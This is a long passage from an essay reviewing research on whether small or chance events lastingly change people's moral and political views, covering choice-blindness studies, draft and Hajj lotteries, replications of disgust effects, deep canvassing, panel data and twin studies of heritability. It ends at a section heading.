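An experimenter can also try to change a view without giving an argument or story. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did this with a magic trick. They gave 160 people a paper questionnaire about moral principles and current moral issues. When participants looked back at their answers, a hidden mechanism had replaced two of the statements with their opposites. Someone who had agreed that the government should not be allowed to monitor people's email now appeared to have agreed that it should. Sixty-nine percent failed to notice at least one of the two reversals, and many gave coherent arguments for a position they had rejected a few minutes earlier. This failure to notice a switched answer is called choice blindness.

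*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg et al., 2018) reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, who corrected only about half of the reversed answers. When participants rated the same issues again a week later, their views were still closer to the false answers than they had originally been. If they had accepted the reversed answers only out of politeness or indifference, the change should not have lasted. The shift was considerably larger in those who had also explained the reasons for "their" view.

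This is evidence that a trivial cause can have an effect that lasts a week. It fits the idea that people partly work out what they believe from what they seem to have said. But the lasting change was local, in people's views on the issue that the researchers had tampered with. A person tricked into defending email monitoring might also come to favour longer prison sentences, but a lasting change in their view of monitoring is no evidence of that.

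In a related line of research, psychologists have long held that people change their attitudes to fit their behaviour, for instance after writing an essay against their own opinion. Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, argue that their replication and their examination of earlier studies raise serious concerns about the reliability of this standard method. The choice blindness experiments use a different method, so this doesn't refute them, but it is a reason to want more independent replications before relying on them heavily.

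### Moving one attitude and measuring its neighbours

The most direct tests come from political science, which distinguishes two things that are easily confused in surveys. A set of views has static constraint if people who hold one tend to hold the others, and dynamic constraint if changing one view changes the others. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, ran survey experiments on convenience samples of the public and political elites, changing one attitude and checking whether related attitudes followed. Even people whose views had high static constraint could change one without changing the rest. A later note, *Errata On Coppock and Green (2022)*, corrects nine errors in the article, none of which affects this conclusion. The note describes the pooled average effect on the other attitudes as small and indistinguishable from zero.

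Psychologists Felicity Turner-Zwinkels and Mark Brandt (2022) asked whether a map of the links between people's political attitudes can predict where a change in one attitude will spread. Keskintürk (2025), in the blog post *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, cites their study alongside Coppock and Green's as evidence that dynamic constraint is weak. A map could predict where a change spreads even if very little of it does. If each link passed on a tenth of a change, an argument that moved someone by one point on immigration would move a neighbouring attitude by a tenth of a point and an attitude two links away by a hundredth, changes that hardly anyone would notice.

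Keskintürk also reports knowing at least a dozen researchers who have looked for dynamic constraint. Their results were usually mixed, negative or confusing, and most of the researchers never published them. This evidence is informal, but if it is typical, the published studies make spread look more common than it is. Keskintürk finds "cognitive intractability" a promising explanation for why changes may not spread. When people learn something new, they may update the belief it is about, but working out what it implies for all their other beliefs would be too hard.

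These studies are about political attitudes, so they are only indirect evidence about moral views. Many political attitudes have a moral side, but someone can stop supporting a policy just because she learns that it doesn't work, which gives her no reason to change her values. A change in a moral principle might affect more of her other views.

*Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (2023) comes closer to testing this, with real students. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues compared 137 Princeton students taking an introductory course in moral philosophy with 62 who were not. At the beginning and end of the semester, they asked both groups about 14 moral controversies, including eating meat, abortion, the death penalty and buying luxuries instead of giving to charity. On the 12 that the course covered, the philosophy students' answers moved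 about a quarter of a point more on a seven-point scale than the other students' did. Their views on the other two, seatbelt laws and vaccine mandates, did not detectably change.

Students who came to rely less on intuition changed their views more. But their views on seatbelts and vaccines did not shift, which suggests that the course changed minds mostly one subject at a time. If students had started distrusting their moral intuitions in general, we might expect those views to change too. However, two questions are a small sample, and students may have had few strong intuitions about seatbelts before the course. Students also chose whether to take the course, although those who took it and those who didn't had similar views and personalities at the start.

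### An average can hide a few large changes

In these experiments, changes spread easily among arguments that bear on the same decision and between similar cases. They sometimes reach a general principle, and in one experiment the change in principle lasted at least six hours. The choice-blindness experiments found changes that lasted a week, on the same issues where the researchers had altered participants' answers. None of the experiments shows a lasting change spreading from one moral subject to a distant one, such as from animals to punishment, and Coppock and Green's results make it unlikely that this usually happens when someone changes their mind.

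A small experience could still reorganise a few people's moral views. In the five-view example, the book about animals reorganised Mara's views only because she was near a tipping point when she read it. Most people in an experiment probably wouldn't be. Suppose a book reorganised the moral views of two readers in every hundred, moving each of their answers by three points on a seven-point scale, and had no effect on the other 98. The average answer would move by only 0.06 points. If people's answers have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, a researcher comparing the two groups' averages afterwards would need roughly 10,000 readers and 10,000 non-readers to have a good chance of detecting this change. If the two readers moved in opposite directions, the average wouldn't move at all.

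Researchers could get round this by counting the people in each group who changed their answers on many unrelated subjects at once, and checking whether the readers included more of them. Oktar and colleagues did something similar. They counted how often students switched sides on an issue, and found that the philosophy students switched more often. But they added up the switches across students, which doesn't show whether many students switched on one issue each or a few switched on nearly everything.

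## Passing influences and lasting effects of life events

Most of the experiments so far followed people for a week or less. To learn how a chance event affects someone's moral views over years, researchers need events that happen to people more or less at random, and they need to interview those people long afterwards. A few such events exist, including two lotteries. But people's answers to moral questions also change when nothing notable has happened to them, so researchers have to distinguish the effect of any event from this ordinary variation.

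### Bitter drinks and bad smells

Tomasik's essay on moral multiplicity lists tiredness and a film seen the day before among the things that affect moral views. Psychologists have tested influences at least as trivial, the best known being disgust. In *Disgust as Embodied Moral Judgment*, Schnall and colleagues (2008) exposed people to sources of disgust, such as a bad smell or a filthy desk, and then asked them to judge other people's conduct. The disgusted participants judged more harshly, mainly if they tended to pay attention to their own bodily sensations. On this evidence, two people with the same values might disagree about right and wrong because one of them could smell something unpleasant.

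Three years later, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz reported a much larger effect from a drink. They gave 57 people water, berry punch or Swedish Bitters, a herbal digestive that most people find revolting. The participants then rated the wrongness of six acts, such as shoplifting, taking bribes, and cooking and eating one's own dead dog. The bitters group judged the acts more harshly than the water group by 1.09 standard deviations, and more harshly than the punch group by 1.22. A randomly chosen person from the bitters group would be a harsher judge than a randomly chosen person from the water group about 78% of the time.

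These results have not held up well. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen person who wasn't disgusted about 53% of the time. The studies also showed some signs of publication bias, in which striking results are more likely to be published. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the effect was -0.01.

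They had found the strongest effects for tastes and smells, so the bitter drink still seemed worth a proper test. In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (2020), Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues pooled eleven replications with 1,137 participants. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average wrongness rating was 70.7 after the bitters, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet drink. In one of their analyses, bitters made people about three points harsher than water did. But the sweet drink, a fruit punch that isn't disgusting, had much the same effect as the bitters. The team concluded that there was little to no support for the original claim.

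This study replicated the drink experiment, not Schnall's, but Ghelfi and colleagues cite a 2016 replication that looked for a stronger effect in people who attend to their bodily sensations and didn't find one. Incidental disgust seems to affect moral judgement very slightly or not at all. The original studies also measured judgements only during or just after the disgusting experience, so they could not show that a smell changes what someone believes the following month.

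Some trivial influences do affect moral judgments. The order of the trolley stories had a large effect on how people judged flipping the switch, in a larger sample than the one in which the bitter drink effect failed to replicate. But each proposed influence needs to be checked separately, because even disgust, for years one of the most popular examples, did not hold up in that replication.

### How often people change their answer for no reason

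Any change in a person's moral views after an event would be easy to spot if those views were otherwise perfectly steady. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) tested how steady they are by asking 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six stories. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not". About a week later, they judged the same stories again, with only the characters' names changed.

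On average, 49% of people gave a different rating the second time, and 14% crossed the midpoint, going from opposing an action to favouring it or the reverse. Those who crossed moved by 3.6 points on average, so their ratings weren't all close to the midpoint. The rate of reversal varied between stories. Only 8% reversed their view of a surgeon who kills a patient for his organs, compared with 20% for someone who diverts poisonous gas towards a single worker.

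A third interview, another week later, helps to show whether these people had reconsidered or their answers were just fluctuating. Someone who has reconsidered and changed her mind should give the new answer again. But the changes generally didn't last, and people who had reversed an answer once were more likely to reverse again. Only 16% said that thinking or talking about the stories had changed their mind about any of them, and this group accounted for only about a sixth of the changes in rating.

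The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, similar to what other researchers have found for general moral statements, so a fair amount of fluctuation is probably normal and not peculiar to artificial dilemmas. If Mara answered a hundred such questions on two successive Mondays, about fourteen of her answers might switch sides even if nothing had happened in between. If she had spent the weekend reading her book, she could easily compare the two lists and conclude that the book had reorganised her moral views.

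Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also counted how many of the six answers each person reversed. The last column below shows roughly what we would expect if each answer independently had a 14% chance of reversing.

| Answers reversed | People in the study | Expected from independent wobble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 40% |
| 1 | 33% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 4% | 3% |
| 4 | 1% | 0.4% |
| 5 or 6 | none | under 0.1% |

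The two columns are close. A few people's answers are less stable than others', so the top row and the lower rows both have slightly higher counts than expected. But there is no separate group whose answers all changed together. That isn't surprising, because nothing had been done to these people and a week is short. The table is mainly useful as a baseline from ordinary life against which a real reorganisation would show up.

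### The draft lottery

On 1 December 1969, the US government held a lottery that gave each birthday a number, which set the order in which young men would be called up for the Vietnam War. The army eventually called men with numbers up to 195, so if two friends were born a day apart, one could be called up and the other not.

A research project had interviewed a national sample of pupils in their last year of high school in 1965, and interviewed them again in 1973, 1982 and 1997. In *Caught in the Draft*, Erikson and Stoker (2011) compared the men in this sample who drew low draft numbers with those who drew high ones. The men with low numbers had become more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic, and were more likely to have left the party they supported as teenagers. A man's draft number influenced these attitudes more than his teenage party did. Whether he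 actually served did not explain the effect, so the threat of being drafted seems to have been enough to cause it.

This result is striking for such a small accident, but the sample was only 260 men. According to the supplementary material to *The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites' Racial Attitudes* (Green and Hyman-Metzger, 2024), the effect appeared only among men who had been heading for college. By the later interviews, the shifts in general ideology and in attitudes to the use of force had shrunk, but men with low lottery numbers still viewed the Vietnam War more negatively. So the lottery appears to have caused a lasting change in views of the war and a broader change that mostly faded.

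Party loyalty is harder to interpret. According to Washington Monthly, Erikson and Stoker wrote of a "cascade" of changes that began with the draft number, and some men who had left their teenage party never went back. Pacific Standard's *For Some Boomers, Political Affiliation A Matter of Chance* quotes the two researchers as saying that the effects lasted "in some cases, evidently a lifetime". But Green, Davenport and Hanson (2018), in *Are There Long-Term Effects of the Vietnam Draft on Political Attitudes*, surveyed men from the draft lotteries in 2014–2016 and found no appreciable differences across a wide range of political attitudes. They also found, in a large database of registered voters, that men with low numbers were no more likely to be registered Democrats. Most of those men were not in the college-bound group that Erikson and Stoker found to be affected, which could dilute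 a real effect. Still, if the lottery had permanently changed the politics of many men, some trace of it would probably appear in the registration data.

Smaller studies at the time found effects in opposite directions. Green and Hyman-Metzger list one from Northwestern University, after the 1969 lottery, in which students with safe numbers were keener on a rapid withdrawal from Vietnam. In another, at three Illinois universities after the 1971 lottery, students with dangerous numbers were keener. In a third study, reactions to the draw depended on what people already believed. It asked 58 nineteen-year-olds how they felt about men who had won or lost. Most sympathised with the losers, but those who believed that the world is just and people get what they deserve thought better of the winners and resented the losers.

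### What the draft did to views on race

Some of the men who drew low numbers went into the army, where white soldiers lived and worked alongside black ones. In their own study, Green and Hyman-Metzger tested whether this changed the white men's views on race. They used a large national survey that has recorded people's birthdays since 1978, and focused on 1,204 white men born from 1950 to 1952. For men of this age, being selected raised the chance of serving by about 17 percentage points.

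Some of the survey's questions were clearly moral, such as whether interracial marriage should be illegal and whether white people have a right to keep black people out of their neighbourhoods. Across 20 measures related to race, the selected men were on average 0.07 standard deviations more favourable to black people over the period from 1978 to 2021. The estimated difference was 0.18 in 1978 and then shrank steadily. At the rate that Green and Hyman-Metzger estimate, it would have reached zero around 2010.

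However, the selected men were no more liberal in general and no more likely to vote Democratic. There was also little sign that they had become more supportive of welfare programmes or of reducing economic inequality. In American politics these views go together with views on race, so if a change in one view tended to change others, we might expect to see it here. Green and Hyman-Metzger connect the result to Coppock and Green's finding that a change in one political attitude seldom changes related ones.

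Even the effect on racial views is uncertain. The researchers had planned to examine 28 outcomes, and the result is no longer statistically significant when they correct for testing that many. They also ran the same test on women, whose birthdays should make no difference because women were never in the draft. Women with "selected" birthdays also had more favourable views, by 0.04 standard deviations, which can only be chance but is more than half the size of the effect in men. But white men whose lottery numbers had little or no effect on whether they served showed no such shift, as we would expect if serving alongside black soldiers caused the effect.

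If the effect is real and did fade, it could have faded in two ways. The men who served might have drifted back to the views they would have held anyway. Or they might have kept their new views while others came to share them, as white Americans in general became much less hostile to interracial marriage over those decades. In the second case, the accident led these men to adopt a view earlier but didn't change the view they eventually held.

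### The Hajj lottery

Pakistan used a lottery to allocate visas for the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca. Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer (2008), in *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj*, compared applicants who won a place with applicants who didn't. Everyone in the study wanted to go, so the comparison avoids the usual problem that pilgrims differ from people who stay at home.

The pilgrims prayed and fasted more, and were less attached to local customs such as amulets and dowries. Their moral views changed too, according to the version of the study published in 2009. They believed more strongly in equality and harmony among ethnic groups, Islamic sects and religions, and were more accepting of education and jobs for women. There was no sign of the hostility to non-Muslims that some outsiders had feared would come with a stronger bond among Muslims.

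Of the events in this section, the pilgrimage lottery comes nearest to a global reorganisation. A single draw led to changes in views about women, foreigners, sects and peace, but it still falls short. Clingingsmith and colleagues think the likely cause was meeting pilgrims from all over the world, and weeks spent among men and women from many countries are partly an experience about women and foreigners. Questions unrelated to the trip, such as whether it is all right to lie to a customer, would tell us more. The researchers also interviewed people within a year of the pilgrimage, and the draft studies suggest that a change seen that early may not last twenty years.

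The lottery draw was a small event followed by a large one, the pilgrimage. A lost visa form that kept Mara at home would have been a small cause of the kind Bandura describes.

### Sons and daughters

A baby's sex is close to random. Ebonya Washington (2008), in *Female Socialization*, compared members of the US Congress who had the same number of children but different numbers of daughters. Those with more daughters voted more liberally, especially on reproductive rights. Having daughters might plausibly lead a father to care more about these issues, and the study became well known.

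Later studies have mostly failed to find the effect. Costa and colleagues (2019), in *Family Ties?*, found little sign of it in more recent Congresses. Lee and Conley (2016), in *Does the Gender of Offspring Affect Parental Political Orientation?*, used surveys of ordinary citizens in 36 countries and found that the sex of the first child made no difference to which party people supported. Clayton, de Kadt and Dumas, in *Daughters Do Not Affect Political Beliefs in a New Democracy*, found no effect in South Africa.

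Washington could still be right about the legislators she studied, but a congressman might vote differently to avoid conflict at home without having changed his mind. If even bringing up a daughter for eighteen years has no reliable effect on parents' political views, we should be wary of stories in which a lunch or a film transforms someone's outlook, unless the person or the moment is unusual.

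### Conversations, classes and psychedelics

Some people deliberately try to change others' moral views. Their successes give a rough idea of what a brief experience can achieve when someone has chosen it carefully, rather than when it happens by accident.

In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied deep canvassing. Canvassers in Miami knocked on doors and talked to people for about ten minutes, asking them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. A comparison group talked about recycling. Those who had talked about prejudice became more favourable to transgender people, and the difference was still there three months later. Broockman and Kalla's 2020 follow-up on immigration found an effect that also lasted for months but was much smaller, at about 0.08 standard deviations. In that study, conversations had an effect only when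 they included an exchange of personal stories, not when they used arguments alone.

Three months is a long time for the effect of a ten-minute conversation to last, but the attitudes that changed were towards the group discussed. Feeling more warmly towards transgender people and supporting a law to protect them does not amount to a reorganised moral outlook.

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) randomly assigned 1,332 students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article and had a 50-minute discussion, and some students also watched a video. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that it is wrong to eat meat from factory farms, compared with 29% of the charity group. According to campus restaurant receipts, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the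 meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

A single class can change students' moral views and, apparently, what some of them eat for lunch. The study's design provides little evidence about whether the change spread to other moral views. The natural way to check whether discussing meat also changed students' views on charity would be to compare them with students who had discussed neither topic, but the study had no such group.

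Psychedelic drugs are perhaps the most likely way for a single afternoon to transform a person's outlook, and many users say they have had this effect, but there is little research on it. Lyons and Carhart-Harris (2018) gave psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, to patients with severe depression, and reported that a week later they felt closer to nature and held less authoritarian political views. The political change was still just detectable after 7 to 12 months. However, the study had only seven patients, and they knew what they had taken. Their depression had also often improved, which might by itself affect someone's politics.

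Larger studies mostly recruit people who have already decided to take the drug. *Psychedelics Alter Metaphysical Beliefs* (Timmermann and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people before and after they attended psychedelic ceremonies, and found that many moved away from the view that everything is physical. That view is metaphysical rather than moral, though changing it could well have moral consequences. But people who book a retreat may already be looking for a new outlook, and might have found one without the drug. People who feel transformed are also more likely to fill in the follow-up survey. A retreat with more applicants than places could solve both problems by allocating places by lottery, as Pakistan did for the Hajj, and later surveying everyone who applied.

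### Do adults' views drift, or return to where they were?

The draft studies suggest that people recover from most shocks to their views. A better test is to follow many people through ordinary life, with all its accidents, and see what happens to their views.

Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, did this with 183 questions from an American survey that interviewed the same people three times, two years apart. They used the third interview much as the dilemma study did. Suppose Mara rates the death penalty at 2 on a seven-point scale in one interview and at 6 in the next. If she has really changed her mind, her third answer should be near 6, and knowing her first answer should not help us predict it. If she has a settled view of about 4 and her answers wobble around it, her third answer will on average be about 4,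 and her first answer will predict it as well as her second.

For most questions, the answers looked more like temporary variation around a settled view than lasting change. Some changes did last, and these were somewhat more common among younger people and on issues with a high public profile. So an adult's views seem to behave more like Hopfield's network, which corrects small disturbances, than like Page's first urn, in which every early draw has a lasting effect.

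Four years may be too short to see slow change, because a person who shifts by a tiny amount each year will look settled over that time, even though they will be quite different after thirty years. In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Philipp Lersch (2023) used much longer panel studies from five countries and found more evidence of lasting change than Kiley and Vaisey had.

According to the "impressionable years" hypothesis, people's attitudes are most open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, and much harder to change afterwards. In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, Krosnick and Alwin (1989) found this pattern in American political attitudes. If it holds for moral views, a chance event at nineteen could help to set the baseline that someone returns to for the rest of her life, while the effect of the same event at fifty would fade. Evidence that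 adults return to a baseline therefore doesn't rule out that chance events shaped it.

The classic example is Bennington, a small American college where young women from mostly conservative families arrived in the 1930s and became more liberal. Decades later, most of them still were. But they were not randomly assigned to Bennington, and many went on to choose liberal friends and husbands, who may have kept their views in place. Green and colleagues present their findings as a counterweight to influential studies of this kind. The men in the draft lottery were at an age when lasting effects would be expected, and the lottery was frightening and directly relevant to politics, yet it had no detectable effect on their political views forty-five years later.

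A rival view, the "lifelong openness" hypothesis, holds that people keep responding to new experiences at any age, and that new experiences gradually replace old ones. Green and Hyman-Metzger think their results fit it. The two hypotheses are hard to separate because older people usually have fewer new experiences. A woman of twenty may leave home, change cities and fall in love within a year. At sixty she may have the same house, husband and newspaper she had at forty, and her views could be stable because she has had few new experiences that might change them. The Hajj is informative here because many pilgrims are well past their twenties, and their views changed when they were put somewhere new.

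I put more weight on the draft and panel evidence than on Bennington, but none of this evidence settles the question for morality. It is mainly about politics, where the issues and parties change every few years and give people new reasons to reconsider their views.

### Finding the few who change completely

The small average effect in the draft study may reflect large changes in a few men. The average effect on racial views was 0.07 standard deviations, but only about one man in six served because of his lottery number. If the lottery affected only those men, the average effect on them was six times as large, at about 0.43. Even among them, many may have kept their views while a few came home with a different view of the world.

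The national survey can't show whether such men existed, because each round covered different people. Finding them would require asking the same people a long list of moral questions several times before the event and several times after it, since people's answers vary from one interview to the next anyway. With only one interview before and one after, about 14% of answers to questions like Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's would reverse even without the event, so an ordinary person would appear to have changed her mind on about five or six questions out of 40.

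A study could instead interview people twice before the event and twice after, and count a view as changed only if the person gives one answer both times before and the opposite answer both times after. If random variation in people's answers is independent between interviews, only about 1% of answers would pass this test by accident. Someone with settled views would have about a one in 20,000 chance of seeming to change on five or more of the 40 questions. If a book reorganised the views of 2% of its readers, a study of a thousand readers would include about twenty such people, and they would be easy to spot. Detecting the same effect by comparing the groups' average answers would take about ten thousand readers.

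Researchers would still need a comparison group, because some people are undecided about nearly everything and would pass the test more often than this calculation allows, and others would go through a divorce or a religious conversion during the study. Interviewing the people who had changed would also help. If they had been unsure of several views beforehand, that would support the idea that a small push can reorganise a person's morals only near a tipping point.

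## Genes, personality and differences between twins

Identical twins who grow up together are the closest available test of whether a different book would have given someone different morals, because no one can live through her twenties twice. Like Ines and Mara, they have the same genes, parents and home, but one may catch pneumonia or make a friend the other never meets. In *Nonshared environment*, Plomin (2024) asks whether things would turn out the same if events were replayed, and concludes from twins that they wouldn't. He is writing about mental illness, but researchers have collected similar data on political and moral views.

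### What two correlations can reveal

Researchers who study twins compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. They ask both kinds the same question and calculate, for each kind, how strongly one twin's answer correlates with the other's. A correlation of 0 means that one twin's answer doesn't help predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts the other's exactly.

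The method divides the differences between people into three parts. One part is genetic. The shared environment is whatever else makes twins raised together alike, such as their parents' religion. The unshared environment is whatever makes them differ apart from genes, and it includes measurement error. If the method's assumptions hold, the correlation between identical twins equals the genetic share plus the shared environment. For fraternal twins, it equals half the genetic share plus the shared environment. The difference between the two correlations is therefore half the genetic share, which leads to three formulas:

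genetic share = 2 × (rMZ - rDZ)

shared environment = 2 × rDZ - rMZ

unshared environment = 1 - rMZ

Here rMZ is the correlation for identical (monozygotic) twins and rDZ the correlation for fraternal (dizygotic) twins. If rMZ is 0.6 and rDZ is 0.4, the genetic share is 0.4, the shared environment 0.2 and the unshared environment 0.4.

These shares describe differences within a population, so they don't mean that 40% of Mara's opposition to the death penalty comes from her genes. They can also make the gap between twins sound smaller than it is, because the typical gap is proportional to the square root of the share attributed to unshared environment. When that share is 0.4, identical twins' answers are on average about 63% as far apart as those of two strangers.

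### Estimates for political and moral views

In *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*, Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005) analysed a survey that asked American twins whether they agreed with 28 items, such as the death penalty and pacifism. On average, about 2,650 pairs of identical twins and 1,750 pairs of fraternal twins responded to each item. The table gives some of the results, with small differences due to rounding.

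| Topic | rMZ | rDZ | Genetic | Shared | Unshared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Abortion | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Pacifism | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.38 | -0.04 | 0.66 |
| Average of 28 topics | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Overall conservatism | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Party affiliation | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

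The estimate for pacifism is negative, which is impossible for a share, so these figures are rough. Genes influence party affiliation much less than they influence most of the 28 attitudes. Alford and colleagues had expected this, because earlier studies had found that children usually take their religious denomination from their parents, while genes have more influence on how religious they are.

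Studies of more general moral concerns have disagreed. Moral foundations theory holds that moral judgement rests on several evolved concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and predicts that differences in these concerns are partly genetic. The political scientist Kevin Smith and his colleagues tested this prediction on Australian twins and found little sign of genetic influence. Smith suggested in the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Study shakes foundation of morals' role in political ideology* that moral intuitions come from people's social environment and unique experiences, not from evolution. Jonathan Haidt, who helped to develop the theory, replied on the website for his book *The Righteous Mind* that the study's first questionnaire was too short and too poor to show anything.

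In *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, Smith and Hatemi (2020) used moral dilemmas instead and found consistent evidence of genetic influence. They also reanalysed the moral foundations data in ways chosen to favour a genetic effect, such as dropping questions on which fraternal twins were at least as alike as identical twins. The genetic share was still at most 0.14 on a 10-question version and 0.24 on a 20-question version, and models with no genetic influence fitted just as well.

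Zakharin and Bates (2022) reached a very different result with two twin samples totalling 2,020 people. They estimated that genes account for 49% of the variation in a general concern with individuals, which covers care and fairness, and 66% of the variation in a general concern with the group, which covers loyalty, authority and purity.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in measurement. Random error lowers the correlations for both identical and fraternal twins, so a poor questionnaire can make a real genetic influence look small. Zakharin and Bates removed much of this error by using a statistical model to isolate what people's answers on several foundations had in common. Smith and Hatemi's best estimate also rose when the questionnaire was longer, and in the American data the genetic share was higher for overall conservatism than for any single topic.

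Chance is another reason estimates of the genetic share differ between studies. The genetic share is twice the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins, so any error in that difference doubles too. Suppose a study has 300 identical and 300 fraternal pairs and finds correlations of 0.4 and 0.3. The formula gives a genetic share of 0.2, but the 95% margin of error is about 0.28 either way. One such study could find a large genetic share and another none, even if both studied the same population with the same questionnaire.

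### Do identical twins have more similar environments?

The method relies on the equal-environments assumption, that the environment makes identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins. Critics say that parents treat identical twins more alike and that identical twins spend more time together. If this makes their views more similar, the formulas count some of the effect of their upbringing as genetic.

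Alford and colleagues defend the assumption. Fraternal twins whose parents wrongly believe they are identical still resemble each other less than identical twins do. Twins who see more of each other don't have more similar attitudes, and studies of twins raised apart also point to genetic influence. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) later tested purely environmental explanations of why twins have similar political views, and found little support for them.

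The unshared share doesn't depend on this assumption, because its formula uses only identical twins. But to estimate how far apart Ines and Mara would end up, we also need to know how much twins affect each other. Ines and Mara are two possible lives of one person, so they never meet, whereas twins can persuade each other. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, studied 1,440 German twin families and found environmental influences that twins shared with each other but not with their other siblings. They suggest that twins influence each other or have the same friends. If so, two separate lives might differ more than twins do. But some twins try to be different from each other, which a person without a twin would have no reason to do.

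### How measurement error inflates the unshared share

If one twin misreads a question or answers it in a bad mood, the formulas count the resulting difference as unshared environment. Suppose that 20% of the variation in people's answers is random error. Then correlations of 0.6 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins would have been 0.75 and 0.5 with perfect measurement. The genetic share would be 0.5 and the shared environment's share 0.25, while the unshared environment's share would fall from 0.4 to 0.25.

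Error this large is realistic. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, people's ratings of dilemmas correlated at only 0.66 from one week to the next. If identical twins' ratings of the same dilemmas correlated at about 0.66, the twins would be about as similar to each other as each was to herself a week before.

Kandler and colleagues corrected for some of this error. They measured authoritarianism, a preference for obedience and convention, and social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others. After the correction, unshared influences accounted for 14% of the variation in authoritarianism and 37% of the variation in social dominance. These figures are lower than most of the uncorrected ones, but they still mean that identical twins were about 37% as far apart as strangers on authoritarianism and 61% as far apart on social dominance. The researchers measured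 these attitudes only once, so the correction couldn't remove the effects of moods that lasted throughout the interview.

Studies of moral traits that don't correct for measurement error may therefore exaggerate how much chance events matter. *Heritability of Justice Sensitivity* examined how strongly people in 244 twin pairs react to injustice. It found that the unshared environment and error together accounted for 67–79% of the variation, but it isn't clear how much of this was error.

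### When twins differ on one subject, do they differ on others?

Twins can also provide evidence about whether a change in one moral view spreads to others. If unshared experiences often reorganise a person's moral views, a twin who differs from her sister on one subject should tend to differ from her on others too.

Kandler and colleagues report that earlier twin studies found substantial overlap in the genetic influences on authoritarianism and social dominance, but little or no overlap in the environmental influences. Whatever made one twin more authoritarian than the other usually didn't also make her more supportive of group hierarchy. This suggests that most of the influences twins don't share affect particular attitudes rather than a person's whole outlook.

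The American survey points the other way. If each unshared influence affected only one of the 28 topics, the effects would mostly cancel out when researchers added up the answers. Assuming an average correlation of 0.1 between topics, unshared influences should then explain less than 20% of the variation in overall conservatism, but Alford and colleagues found 35%. So some unshared influences may have moved many of a twin's political views in the same direction. They needn't have been small, since marrying a conservative or joining a church could have this effect.

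Views on closely related subjects do seem to be linked. In the justice study, a twin who was more sensitive than her sister to seeing injustice also tended to be more troubled by benefiting from it or causing it. The correlations between the unshared influences on these sensitivities ranged from 0.24 to 0.65. But the twins rated themselves on every question, so a habit of giving strong answers could produce the same pattern.

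Genes can also make views cluster without any link between the views themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *Sex, Drugs, and Genes* describes a study of 8,118 Finnish twins that found some of the same genetic factors influence views on both recreational drugs and casual sex. Genes could have the same role here as the two villages in the earlier example, so an argument that changed someone's mind about drugs might not affect her view of casual sex.

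### The unshared environment is more than small experiences

The unshared share for a moral view includes the effects of large experiences that only one twin goes through, such as a war or a divorce. It leaves out small experiences that affect both twins in the same way. If both twins read Mara's book at nineteen and gave up meat, the book would count as shared environment. So an unshared share of 30% doesn't mean that small experiences cause 30% of the differences between people.

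Some of the unshared environment may not come from experiences. Plomin describes experiments on the Amazon molly, a fish that reproduces by cloning itself, in which researchers put genetically identical fish in separate tanks with identical conditions. The fish already differed in swimming speed on the first day, and these differences predicted their speed ten weeks later. Small random differences in development may have a similar effect on human brains. Plomin also notes that identical twins differ by about five early mutations on average.

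He reports that after thirty years of research, measured differences in experience, such as how parents treat each child, explain only 1–2% of the variation in mental illness. When researchers interviewed pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had suffered from major depression, just one pair traced the difference to a single event, a motorcycle accident. This suggests that dramatic turning points are rare, at least for mental illness, though thousands of small experiences could still add up without any one having a detectable effect. Moral views may be different, since a book is more likely to contain an argument for a moral view than a cause of depression.

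The genetic share can also include the effects of experiences. Suppose that Ines and Mara are both curious and argumentative, partly because of their genes, and tend to make friends like themselves. If Mara misses a lunch like Singer's, she may hear the argument from another friend a year later. In a study of real twins, the formulas would count this effect as genetic, even though it came through conversations. Genes can therefore make a particular chance event matter less by making similar events likely.

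### Personality and the views of philosophers

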